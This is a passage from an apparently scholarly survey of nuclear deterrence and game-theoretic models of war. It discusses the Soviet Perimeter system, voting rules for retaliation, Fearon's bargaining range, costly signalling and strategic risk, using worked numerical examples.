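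An attacker would gain nothing by killing the American leadership, because the doomsday machine could retaliate without their orders. It would deter only an attacker who knew about it. Kahn thought that a good deterrent should be persuasive as well as frightening, but also controllable and hard to set off by accident. A coding error in the machine could end human life, and nobody could call it off after a real but limited attack. Kahn rejected it for these reasons. It would also do nothing to protect West Berlin unless its owner programmed it to destroy the world over the loss of a city.

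The Soviet Union built a much less extreme system called Perimeter, which it tested in November 1984 and put into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could give orders. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired officers and designers, whose accounts differ on some details. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for loss of contact with the leadership and for sensor readings of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both occurred, the crew would launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but decided against it.

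Such a system could greatly reduce the gain from killing the leadership. Suppose an attack on Moscow has a 90 per cent chance of preventing retaliation when only the leaders can order it. In the worked model, a disarming strike with that chance of success is worth 2.5 to the attacker. If Perimeter would still send the order in 70 per cent of cases where the leaders died, that chance falls to 27 per cent and the strike is worth -3.8.

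But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, brought it to wide public attention in the *New York Times* in October 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. American leaders who did not know about the system would have kept assuming the higher figure, so it could not have deterred them. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, gave another reason for building it. Soviet leaders who received an uncertain radar warning could wait, because they knew that someone would retaliate if the attack was real and killed them. On this account, Perimeter reduced the danger of a mistaken launch and did not have to be public to do so.

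Perimeter could still have launched a strike by mistake. A nuclear accident during a crisis might have both triggered its sensors and cut communications. The crew could refuse to fire, which guarded against this but also made retaliation slightly less certain. The leadership also had to activate the system first, so a false reading in ordinary times should not have caused a launch.

North Korea, by contrast, made its plan public in a September 2022 law, which provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. South Korea had announced in 2016 that it would strike the North's leadership if the North launched a nuclear attack, and the law seems to be a response to such plans. With it, North Korea warned that killing its leader, Kim Jong Un, would not prevent retaliation. South Korea kept its plans anyway. The law gives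 an enemy less reason to kill Kim alone but may give it more reason to destroy the missiles in the same attack, so the law's value still depends on whether the missiles would survive.

The text does not specify whether a machine or an officer would give the order, and outsiders have not confirmed that any automatic equipment exists. Because the text reserves decisions on nuclear weapons to Kim in other circumstances, the "automatic" strike may simply mean that commanders have their orders in advance. The trigger is broader than the one Hoffman describes for Perimeter, since the command only has to be in danger and the attack may be conventional. During a crisis, a commander who lost contact with Pyongyang because of a power failure or a cyber attack might wrongly conclude that the condition had been met.

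### How sensitive should the trigger be?

Any trigger for retaliation involves the choice that Schelling's radar crews faced, between missing a real attack and reacting to a false alarm. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats this as a problem of sorting attacks from non-attacks, much as engineers judge a radar or doctors judge a medical test. The setting is an imagined alliance whose members own their weapons jointly and vote on whether to retaliate. Each member votes for retaliation with probability p after a real attack and with probability q when there has been none, or when somebody else was responsible. If all members have the same p and q, vote independently, and need at least k votes out of n, the chance of retaliation after a real attack is

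R = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ(1 - p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Replacing p with q gives F, the chance of mistaken retaliation.

One of Aambø's examples has four members, with p = 0.85 and q = 0.05. The table below gives R and F for each rule and shows what happens if the attack kills one member before the vote.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | The same, with one member killed | Mistaken retaliation |
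|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0% | 0.0006% |

Aambø prefers the rule with the largest gap between R and F. Myerson uses the same gap to measure how well a threat deters. Here the two-vote rule has the largest gap, at 97 percentage points. It also does best on average across the 14 sets of probabilities that Aambø tries. Excluding one set in which members can barely tell an attack from a false alarm, its R averages about 0.92 and its F about 0.12. Aambø calls this majority rule, but the paper defines a majority as more than half the votes, which would require three of the four.

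The gap is a questionable guide for nuclear weapons because it gives a mistaken strike the same weight as a failure to retaliate. If each false alarm has a 12 per cent chance of causing a mistaken strike, the chance of at least one such strike over ten false alarms is 72 per cent. If the chance per alarm is 1.4 per cent, the chance over ten is still 13 per cent.

A defender may also need much less credibility than the two-vote rule provides. Aambø's attacker, like the one in the worked model, attacks when R is below B/(B + C), where B is the prize and C the damage. For a prize of 4 and damage of 6, the threshold is again 0.4. Requiring three votes is enough to deter this attacker, even if he can kill one member first, and produces about one-thirtieth as many mistakes as requiring two. Requiring all four would be a poor choice, because he could prevent retaliation by killing any one member.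 If retaliation would do a hundred times as much damage as the prize is worth, a 1 per cent chance of it is enough to deter, so the defender has little reason to accept more false alarms to make retaliation more certain.

These low error rates depend heavily on the members making mistakes independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. If all four rely on the same radar and a fault misleads them all, every rule gives a 5 per cent chance of mistaken retaliation. For the three-vote rule, that is about a hundred times the figure in the table. Separate kinds of evidence help, and Perimeter's crew had both explosions and broken communications to consider, though they could not have identified the attacker from either.

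## 1989 to 2007: when a first-strike advantage leads to war

A sensitive trigger is most dangerous when the side that moves first does much better than the side that waits. Strategists in the 1950s thought that a large enough first-strike advantage could push frightened governments into war. From the late 1980s, political scientists examined this idea with game theory and found that a crisis can stay peaceful despite the advantage. They also worked out how large the advantage has to be, compared with the losses from war, before no peaceful settlement can hold.

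### Stability despite the advantage

Ellsberg's inequality takes the chance of an enemy attack as given, but that chance should depend on how the enemy compares striking with waiting. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that are completely stable even though striking first is better than being struck. Four general conditions together guarantee this stability, so an unstable crisis must violate at least one of them. Powell concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

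The result assumes just two nuclear superpowers. Powell (2009) dropped this assumption in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of a book first printed in 1990. With M superpowers, a crisis is still completely stable if each would need to think war more than (M - 1)/M likely before a first strike made sense. That threshold is 67 per cent for three powers, 75 per cent for four and 80 per cent for five.

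A rough calculation suggests why the figure rises. Suppose three powers agree about how likely each is to strike first. Only one can be first, so the three chances add up to at most 100 per cent, and on average a power sees at most a 67 per cent chance that another will be first. If each would strike only when that chance is above 67 per cent, at least one has no reason to strike. The other two can work this out, and with only two powers left the average chance is at most 50 per cent, so at least one of them has no reason to strike either. The last power then has no first strike to fear.

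A cheap retaliatory system could break the two-power condition by letting more governments afford nuclear retaliation. Ellsberg's critical risk works much like Powell's threshold. In the earlier example, a rival facing exposed American bombers had a critical risk of 0.4, too low for the guarantee of peace to cover even three powers. Once the bombers were protected, it was 0.8, enough for four powers but not five. Falling short of the threshold doesn't make war certain, because Powell's conditions are sufficient for peace but may not be necessary.

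Nuclear stability may also make smaller wars more likely. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) models the incentive to strike first as depending on the other side's ability to retaliate and on what each side expects the other to do. In this model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, presumably because a border clash that could set off a nuclear strike is too dangerous. If so, a cheap and survivable means of retaliation could rule out a disarming strike but leave a rival freer to try a limited conventional attack.

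### The bargaining range

Because war destroys lives and wealth, some division of the disputed goods should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. He illustrated part of his answer with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to stop them, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever gets shot cannot punish the other later.

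Fearon turned this into a condition on the costs of war. Two countries, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is x. If A attacks first, it wins everything with probability f. If B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability s. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever starts it.

Attacking is worth f - a to A, so A keeps the peace only if x is at least f - a. For B, attacking is worth 1 - s - b, and B's peaceful share is 1 - x. B therefore keeps the peace only if x is no more than s + b. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that neither side would break by attacking, runs from f - a to s + b. It exists only if

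f - s ≤ a + b.

No peaceful division is possible when the amount A's chance of winning rises by moving first exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 when it strikes first and 0.4 when B does, and war costs each side 0.15. Neither side then gains by attacking as long as A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55. If B is the defender and its cost of war falls to 0.04, A still needs at least 0.45, but B will attack if A holds more than 0.44, so no division satisfies both.

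Some divisions, including an even split, would still leave both sides better off than an open war. If both attack at once and each wins half the time, A can expect 0.35 and B 0.46. But B could expect 0.56 by attacking without warning, which is more than it would get from an even split. This is the gunslingers' problem again, and neither country can solve it by promising not to attack.

The table shows what happens if B's new weapons also hurt A more, or if both sides protect their forces so that moving first matters less.

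| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A hold | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs of 0.15 each | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| B's cost falls to 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.44 | none |
| B's cost falls to 0.04, A's rises to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| B's cost falls to 0.04, winning chances become 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Retaliation that is cheap for B and expensive for A can therefore make peace easier to keep. To restore the original width, A's cost has to rise by as much as B's falls, here from 0.15 to 0.26. But the range also moves, and in the third row an even split is no longer peaceful because B now does better by attacking than by accepting half. Peace then requires A to give up part of its half, and a government that has held that half for decades may refuse.

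The range disappears in the second row because B has become readier to start a war, while A's incentives have not changed. A low execution cost has this effect only if B's equipment can be used to attack as well as to retaliate. An air defence battery that cannot leave home soil would not have it. Fearon's formula also assumes that a country under attack fights back. If A had hoped that B would give in, cheaper retaliation would remove that hope and make attacking less attractive.

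"Offensive advantage" can also mean that attacking is cheaper than defending. This narrows the bargaining range but never closes it, as long as war costs something and moving first does not improve the chance of winning. The term can also mean that military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely. Fearon argues that this can widen the range, because governments that care most about survival will find war less attractive.

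Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often close the bargaining range completely. In July 1914 European leaders had extreme ideas about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Moving first became an important concern only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks a narrow range mattered because it left so little room for error that a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

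### A bolder defender

B's greater readiness to attack has a counterpart in nuclear crises, where neither side would deliberately choose all-out war. Schelling described such crises as brinkmanship, a contest in which each side lets the risk of losing control grow until one backs down. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. If both sides know who has more resolve, the less resolute one backs down at once. Crises happen only when each side may believe it has more.

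If a government values prevailing at 4, backing down at 0 and suffering a nuclear strike at -36, it will accept up to a 10 per cent chance of a strike. If it then gains a missile defence that stops half of all attacks, and it prevails whenever the defence works, it will accept up to a 20 per cent chance of an attack. In this simple example, the highest chance of a missile landing that it will accept is still 10 per cent.

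Powell's fuller analysis is less reassuring. He finds that missile defence would make a hostile state somewhat more likely to back down. But unless the defence is extremely effective, it would probably also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk of a weapon getting through. American leaders would press harder because doing so had become less dangerous, even if they did not overrate the system. Anything else that reduced the expected losses from fighting could have the same effect.

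Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, takes a more favourable view of weapons aimed at an enemy's forces. In his models, a government with such weapons can persuade its adversary that there is some chance it would launch a nuclear attack as a last resort, even though it could not attack with confidence. A small chance may be enough to make an otherwise unbelievable threat credible.

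### Strength that a government cannot show

A defender with better means of retaliation might try to widen the bargaining range by telling its rival about them. Fearon explains that this often fails because a government with weak forces would make the same claim, so the rival learns little from it. Governments may also want a reputation for losing less from fighting than they really would, to discourage later challenges. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings in advance, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

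A state can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and they had refused repeated offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army could fight and, thanks to good intelligence, about Russian weaknesses in the region. If Russia had known what Japan knew, it might have offered better terms. But telling Russia how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

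The same difficulty applies to cheap means of retaliation that depend on hiding. If a defender reveals where its missiles are or how its network works, its threat becomes more credible, but the missiles or network become less likely to survive a first strike.

### The closing window

A new means of retaliation usually takes time to build, so an attacker who sees it coming may strike before it is ready. Powell (2006) argues that this problem and the gunslingers' have the same basic cause, a large and rapid shift in power. An attacker who waits a year gives the defender time to finish its new system, just as a gunslinger who waits gives the other the chance to shoot first.

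In the opening model, suppose the attacker can challenge the defender today for a prize worth 2 and again tomorrow for a prize worth 4. If the defender retaliates, the attacker always loses the prize and suffers 6 units of damage. The chance of retaliation, p, is 0.3 today. A new system will raise it to 0.5 tomorrow, unless the attacker strikes today and stops the defender from finishing the system.

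| What the attacker does | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes today, so that p stays at 0.3 | -0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Waits while the defender builds the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits when there is no new system | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A strike today loses the attacker 0.4 on average, so the attacker would not launch it for today's prize alone. The attacker accepts the loss to keep tomorrow's opportunity, which is worth 1.0 as long as p stays at 0.3. If the defender had no new system coming, the attacker would do better to wait and challenge only tomorrow, so the plan to deter tomorrow's attack causes an additional one today.

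The window is fairly easy to close with these numbers. Striking today is worth nothing if the defender can temporarily raise today's chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.375, or if a strike has only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the system. The defender could also build in secret, or hand over 0.9 of today's prize at the start. Taking the remaining 1.1 by force would then be worth slightly less than nothing, even counting tomorrow's opportunity. The defender has to make this concession today, because tomorrow it will have no reason to.

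Fearon's version covers many periods and lets the rising side make new demands once it is stronger. Let P be the rising side's chance of winning a war now and Q its chance from the next period on. Let c be the declining side's cost of war, and d the weight that both give to each period compared with the one before. The declining side attacks now if

dQ - P > c(1 - d)².

If d is 0.9, P is 0.40 and war costs the declining side twice what the disputed goods yield in a year, the right-hand side is 0.02. If the other side's chances then rise to 0.46, the left-hand side is 0.014 and peace holds. If they rise to 0.50, the left-hand side is 0.05 and the declining side attacks, even if it is offered everything in dispute for the first year.

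Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power partly because a stronger Russia could follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which threatened Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but it was probably not the only cause.

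A defender that wants only to keep what it has should alarm its rival less than Fearon's rising power would, because the rival loses the chance of a profitable attack but faces no new demands. The rival may not believe that the defender's aims are so limited, however, particularly if the new weapons could also support an offensive. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by limiting its new strength, and great powers that gained territory in earlier centuries were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

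Concessions are riskier when they affect each side's later strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A defender who gives up a radar site or a mountain pass to gain time could face the same problem.

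### What would fighting solve?

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that these explanations cover only the start of a war. If governments fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, fighting must remove that distrust before they can stop. Destroying one side would remove it, but by their count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. A theory that cannot explain these settlements does not fully explain why the same governments could not settle earlier.

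Their answer depends on what happens after a surprise attack. A potential victim can deter an attack by threatening to fight a long war. But both sides would usually rather make peace quickly, and an attacker who knows this is more tempted to strike because it expects a short war with few losses.

In an example that follows the rules of their model, two equal sides fight battles that each destroy 10 units of the resources they own or dispute. If only one side attacks, it has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the other and taking everything left. If both fight, each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If neither side is destroyed, they can bargain again.

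With 65 units at stake, peace gives each side 32.5. A surprise attack would leave 55 units, and both sides would then settle, so the attack is worth 33 on average and peace fails. With 75 units at stake, peace gives each side 37.5. A surprise attack would leave 65 units, but the sides could not settle until after another battle, so the attack is worth only 35 and peace holds. Leventoğlu and Slantchev find more generally that wars can end only at particular moments, after fighting has destroyed enough to make the threat of continuing believable. By then, both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the prize.

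They conclude that a large and rapid shift in power causes war only if the sides also cannot threaten each other with a sufficiently costly fight. Cheap retaliation is therefore more likely to preserve peace than Fearon's range alone suggests, because a defender with low costs can more credibly threaten to keep fighting. But the defender needs enough surviving forces to do so, and the threat deters only if continued fighting is costly for the attacker.

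### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways a defender can convince rivals that it will fight. It can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back whatever happens, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty if it later backs down. Public promises can tie a government's hands when voters punish leaders who break them, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost.

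In a simple example, keeping a province is worth 5 to a determined government and 2 to a hesitant one. Either would win a war half the time and lose 1.5 from the fighting, so war is worth 1 on average to the determined government and -0.5 to the hesitant one. Giving up the province is worth 0, so the hesitant government would rather do that than fight. Rivals cannot tell which type of government they face.

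If a military exercise costs 2.5, only the determined government will hold it, because the hesitant one would be paying 2.5 to keep something worth 2. Rivals who see the exercise can therefore infer that the government is determined. If the exercise costs 1.5, the hesitant government would hold it too, and rivals would learn nothing. A cheaper signal can thus deter less than an expensive one. Cheaper retaliation differs from a cheaper display of resolve because it also changes what the government will do when attacked.

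Suppose instead that the government makes a public promise and would suffer a political penalty of 1 for breaking it. Even the hesitant government would now fight, because war at -0.5 is better than retreat at -1. If this deters the rival, the government loses nothing by making the promise. Fearon therefore found that tying hands gives a defender a higher payoff on average than sinking costs. But some rivals will attack anyway, and then the hesitant government fights a war it would otherwise have avoided.

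Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising troops uses up money that can't be recovered, but also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with giving in. In his model, when neither attack nor defence has an advantage, a side's chance of victory equals its share of total mobilisation. For example, a defender might value a territory at 0.5 and face a cost of fighting of 0.3. If both sides have spent 0.2 on mobilisation, fighting is worth -0.05 to the defender, so it gives in. If the defender has spent 0.4 and the other side still 0.2, its chance of winning is two-thirds and fighting is worth about 0.03, so it stands firm.

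So armies can create a commitment as well as signal one. The results are more complicated than in models that include only one of these effects. Governments can sometimes bluff successfully with real forces, and peace may require larger forces than war does. When a defender is unsure how much its opponent values the territory, it may arm enough to commit itself but too little to make the opponent back down. Both then prefer war to giving in. Cheaper weapons would make this kind of commitment less expensive, for both sides if both could buy them.

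Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a way to make sunk costs much smaller. Before a government knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule that fixes which costly action it will take at each level of resolve. Rivals know the rule, so the action only has to be visible and no longer has to be expensive enough to discourage bluffing. In the example above, a determined government normally has to spend at least 2 to prove its resolve, but under such a rule it could spend almost nothing.

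The rule can reverse the usual meaning of a signal. If the government will probably turn out to be determined, the cheapest arrangement is to hold no exercise when it is determined and spend a little on one when it is hesitant. Rivals would then read the absence of an exercise as a sign of resolve.

Unlike a doomsday machine, the rule leaves the government free to decide whether to fight. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce it, and they compare it with DEFCON, the American system of alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, keeping bombers ready was burning out large amounts of spare parts, but Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in the alert. However, officials choose the DEFCON level. A hesitant government would have a strong reason to interfere with a rule that exposed its hesitation, and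 it is hard to see how a law or an algorithm could measure the resolve of the leaders who control it.

Tying hands still gives the defender more when it can create a large enough penalty for breaking its promise, but there is little evidence that real audience costs are usually that large. With a penalty of only 0.3, the hesitant government in the example would rather break its promise than fight, so it might bluff. Rivals would then sometimes test the promise and end up fighting a determined government. Sawada and colleagues find that for this reason small penalties lead to more war than sunk costs do, and that a defender can sometimes gain from being less able to punish itself. Their new rule costs less than ordinary sunk costs and carries the same chance of war.

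### How often governments strike first out of fear

In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter defined pre-emptive wars as those a government starts because it expects to be attacked very soon. He counted three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Preemptive War*, a set of lecture notes from Game Theory 101, gives the usual explanation from Fearon's model for why such wars are rare: the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the costs of war.

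Even this short list is disputable because historians still disagree about the causes of the First World War. A count of wars also cannot show how dangerous a first-strike advantage is without the number of crises that involved a large advantage but ended peacefully. If there were only ten, three wars would be an alarming number. Some governments may have avoided war by making concessions because they feared a surprise attack, and the count omits those cases. It also omits wars with another main cause in which the advantage of moving first had narrowed the bargaining range.

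Preventive motives, meaning the wish to fight before a rival grows stronger, seem to have mattered more often than pre-emptive ones. Fearon considers them both more common and more important. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is probably too sweeping, because a government that wants a war for other reasons can easily say that time is against it. Counts that combine pre-emptive and preventive wars range from about a fifth to a third of major wars since Napoleon, depending on how strictly one defines the motive.

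## 2004 to 2026: mutual fear in theory and in the laboratory

Schelling's first model of surprise attack offers one reason why pre-emptive wars might be rare. Mutual fear does not escalate if both sides know that the chance of an accidental attack is small. Real governments lack this shared knowledge because each has to guess the other's intentions. From 2004, economists showed that a little private information can make fear escalate, even between two governments that both much prefer peace.

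### How a small doubt spreads

In 2004 Baliga and Sjöström made this argument about the decision to acquire new weapons. Their survey *Causes of War* applies it to the decision to attack, and gives each government a private cost of attacking, such as the political damage of looking like the aggressor. In an example that fits their model, peace is worth 50 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 70 minus the attacker's cost, and its victim gets 10. If both attack, each gets 40 minus its own cost. A government with a cost below 20 attacks whatever it expects the other to do, and one with a cost above 30 never attacks. A government with a cost between 20 and 30 attacks only if it thinks the other side is likely enough to attack.

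Now suppose that costs range evenly from 19.8 to 29.9. Only the 2 per cent of governments with costs below 20 would attack in any case. But a 2 per cent chance of facing one of them is enough to make governments with costs just above 20 attack as well, which raises the share to 4 per cent. That frightens governments with slightly higher costs into attacking, and the share rises to 6 per cent, then 8, and eventually 100. War is certain in this Hobbesian trap, although 98 per cent of governments would have kept the peace if they had trusted the other side to do the same.

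The result is fragile because all governments attack only if none is certain to stay peaceful. If costs ranged up to 32 instead of 29.9, about one government in six would never attack, and the process would stop with only 9 per cent attacking.

War is also less likely if governments must mobilise before they can attack, and each can see whether the other has mobilised before deciding whether to attack. In the original example, about 97 per cent of governments would then choose not to mobilise, and the chance of war would fall from certainty to about 4 per cent. A government that stays unmobilised risks being caught by one of the few real aggressors, but it shows everyone else that they have nothing to fear from it. A retaliatory force that is always ready to fire cannot give this reassurance unless it is plainly useless for attack.

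### Greed and fear in a single condition

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate two reasons for attacking in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. In each period, two armed groups decide whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. If neither attacks, both receive the benefits of peace and face the same choice again. Any attack starts a war that ends the game. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the value of attacking a peaceful opponent, W the value of a war in which both attack at once, and S the value of being attacked while peaceful. F is higher than W, which is higher than S.

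A greedy government responds to the predatory motive, F - V, the gain from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. A frightened government responds to the pre-emptive motive, W - S, the gain from attacking an opponent who is about to attack anyway.

Under complete information, both sides know all these values, and each knows that the other knows them. Peace can then last if V is at least as high as F. W and S make no difference, because neither side expects an attack while both are keeping the peace.

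Strategic risk is the danger that the other side sees the situation differently and attacks. In the model, the benefit of peace varies, and each side receives its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. When the two sides are equally strong, peace can last only if

V - F > W - S.

Suppose that peace is worth 12, a surprise attack 7.5, a simultaneous war 5, and being the victim of a surprise attack -5.5. Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so under complete information it can last. But if each side has only an estimate of the value of peace, a side whose estimate is below 7.5 attacks whatever it expects the other to do. A side whose estimate is slightly above 7.5 has almost nothing to gain from peace and a lot to lose if the other's estimate is slightly lower, so it attacks too. This makes peace too risky for a side with a slightly higher estimate.

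The process stops at 18. A side whose estimate is 18 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees an even chance that the other will attack. Staying peaceful is worth half of 18 plus half of -5.5, or 6.25. Attacking is worth half of 7.5 plus half of 5, which is also 6.25. Peace fails because its actual value is only 12, which is below 18. The stopping point stays the same even if the errors are tiny, although with smaller errors the process takes more steps to get from 7.5 to 18.

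Schelling had rejected this kind of "he thinks we think" reasoning because each layer needed a separate guess, but here a single source of error produces every layer. With the values above, a side prefers to wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below Schelling's threshold of 30 per cent. Under strategic risk, peace can last only if this threshold is above 50 per cent, so each side must be willing to wait even when it thinks an attack is as likely as not. In Schelling's first example, the threshold is exactly 50 per cent.

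Even when the condition holds, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that is sure of being attacked always does better to attack, however valuable peace is. Real leaders also seem unlikely to follow the reasoning through dozens of steps. The model is more convincing as an account of which crises are fragile than as a prediction that every fragile peace will collapse.

### Why more weapons can help or hurt

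If both sides acquire more weapons, war becomes worse for both. Under complete information, this always makes peace easier to keep because it lowers F. Under strategic risk, the fall in S also matters, because a side with more to lose from being surprised has more reason to strike first. More weapons then make peace harder to keep if S falls by more than F and W combined.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel illustrate this with a contest for a prize. Each side expects a share of the prize equal to its share of the weapons, minus the damage from the other side's weapons. Surprise makes the attacker's weapons count for more and the victim's for less. For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, and surprise multiplies the attacker's weapons by 1.5 and the victim's by 0.5. A side suffers no serious damage until it faces the equivalent of 150 weapons, and then it loses 8.

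| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Peace must be worth, complete information | Peace must be worth, strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 110 | 7.5 | 5 | -5.5 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 200 | 7.5 | -3 | -5.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 400 | -0.5 | -3 | -5.5 | -0.5 | 2 |

If peace is worth 12, it can last with 90 weapons on each side but not with 110, because a surprise attacker can then do serious damage while the victim, or a side in an open fight, cannot. With 200, an open fight is as destructive as a surprise attack, so a government that fears being attacked no longer gains much by striking first. With 400, even the victim of a surprise attack can devastate the attacker, and both motives for attacking are weak.

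The paper uses this pattern to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped keep the Cold War from becoming a direct war and that semi-automatic weapons have made African civil wars worse. It does not test either belief, and civil wars differ from the Cold War in many other ways. The reassuring result in the last row also depends on enough of the victim's weapons surviving a first strike, since half its force can still do serious damage. A country with a few exposed nuclear missiles is closer to the case in the second row, however destructive each missile is.

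Equal strength is not always safest either. Suppose one side keeps 110 weapons and the other becomes overwhelmingly strong. The weak side gains nothing by attacking first, because it loses as badly either way. The strong side therefore need not fear a pre-emptive attack, and peace can last if it is worth more than 10. The weak side still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. In practice the strong side would probably use its advantage to demand concessions, but the model rules out negotiation.

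### When only the defender's costs fall

Cheaper retaliation usually benefits one side first. For two unequal sides, A and B, peace under strategic risk requires V to be higher than both sides' values of F, and

(V - F for A) × (V - F for B) > (W - S for A) × (W - S for B).

In the first row of the table, peace has to be worth at least 10. If B, the defender, buys equipment that helps only after a surprise attack on it, raising its S from 2.5 to 4.5, that minimum falls to 8.6, because B is less afraid of being surprised and no more tempted to attack. If the equipment instead saves B 4 units however a war starts, the minimum rises to 12.7. B's fear is unchanged because W and S rise together, but its temptation to attack is much greater.

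The basic benefit of a lower execution cost is that retaliation becomes more likely. This model cannot show that benefit because every attack in it leads to war, but lowering the attacker's F can represent it. If A's gain from surprise falls by 2 in the second case, peace still has to be worth 12.4, because B's own temptation is now the main obstacle. The benefit would be larger if A had been the more tempted side at the start, as people usually assume in discussing deterrence.

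Chassang and Padró i Miquel examine one-sided protection more closely in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008; journal version 2009). Under complete information, a shield owned by one side always makes peace harder to keep, because it works just as well against justified retaliation as against aggression. The issue had arisen in 2002, when President George W. Bush began to deploy a new missile defence system. The United States presented the system as harmless because it only reduced the damage from an incoming strike, while Russia and China called the plans destabilising.

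Under strategic risk, the shield also gives its owner less to fear from a surprise attack. But this benefit comes only in the first period of a war, when it matters who struck first, whereas the shield protects an aggressor from retaliation in every later period. Suppose that the shield saves its owner 0.1 in each period of ordinary fighting and reduces a surprise attacker's gain by 0.1, that striking at the same time as the enemy is worth 2 more than being surprised, and that each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. For the shield to help peace, it would have to save the victim of a surprise attack at least 0.95 in the first period, more than nine times what it saves in any other period.

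Much of this result comes from the assumption that war never ends. If the fighting in the example lasted only two periods and then stopped on the same terms whoever had started it, the shield would need to save the victim only about 0.09. It would then help peace even if it protected its owner equally well in both periods. Since most wars end in a settlement, the model probably exaggerates the danger.

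An alliance can avoid the problem if the ally fights only when its partner is the victim, because this reduces the partner's fear without helping it attack. NATO's mutual defence clause is written this way. But everyone must be able to see who attacked first, or the alliance has the same effect as a shield. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this concern has shaped relations between the United States and Taiwan. The American law that replaced the two countries' defence treaty in 1979 contains no promise of collective defence.

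### When a costlier war brings more challenges

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, study limited challenges instead of surprise attacks. One side moves irreversibly into disputed territory, and the other has to concede or fight. Their recent examples are Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea. A side that challenges alone claims as much as the other will give up without fighting. If both sides challenge at once, neither can retreat and they go to war. Each side knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's.

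Challenges are strategic complements if each side has more reason to challenge when it expects the other to do so, and strategic substitutes if it has less. Schelling's burglar and householder are an example of complements, since each is more likely to shoot if he expects the other to. A game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, is an example of substitutes, because a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve should swerve himself.

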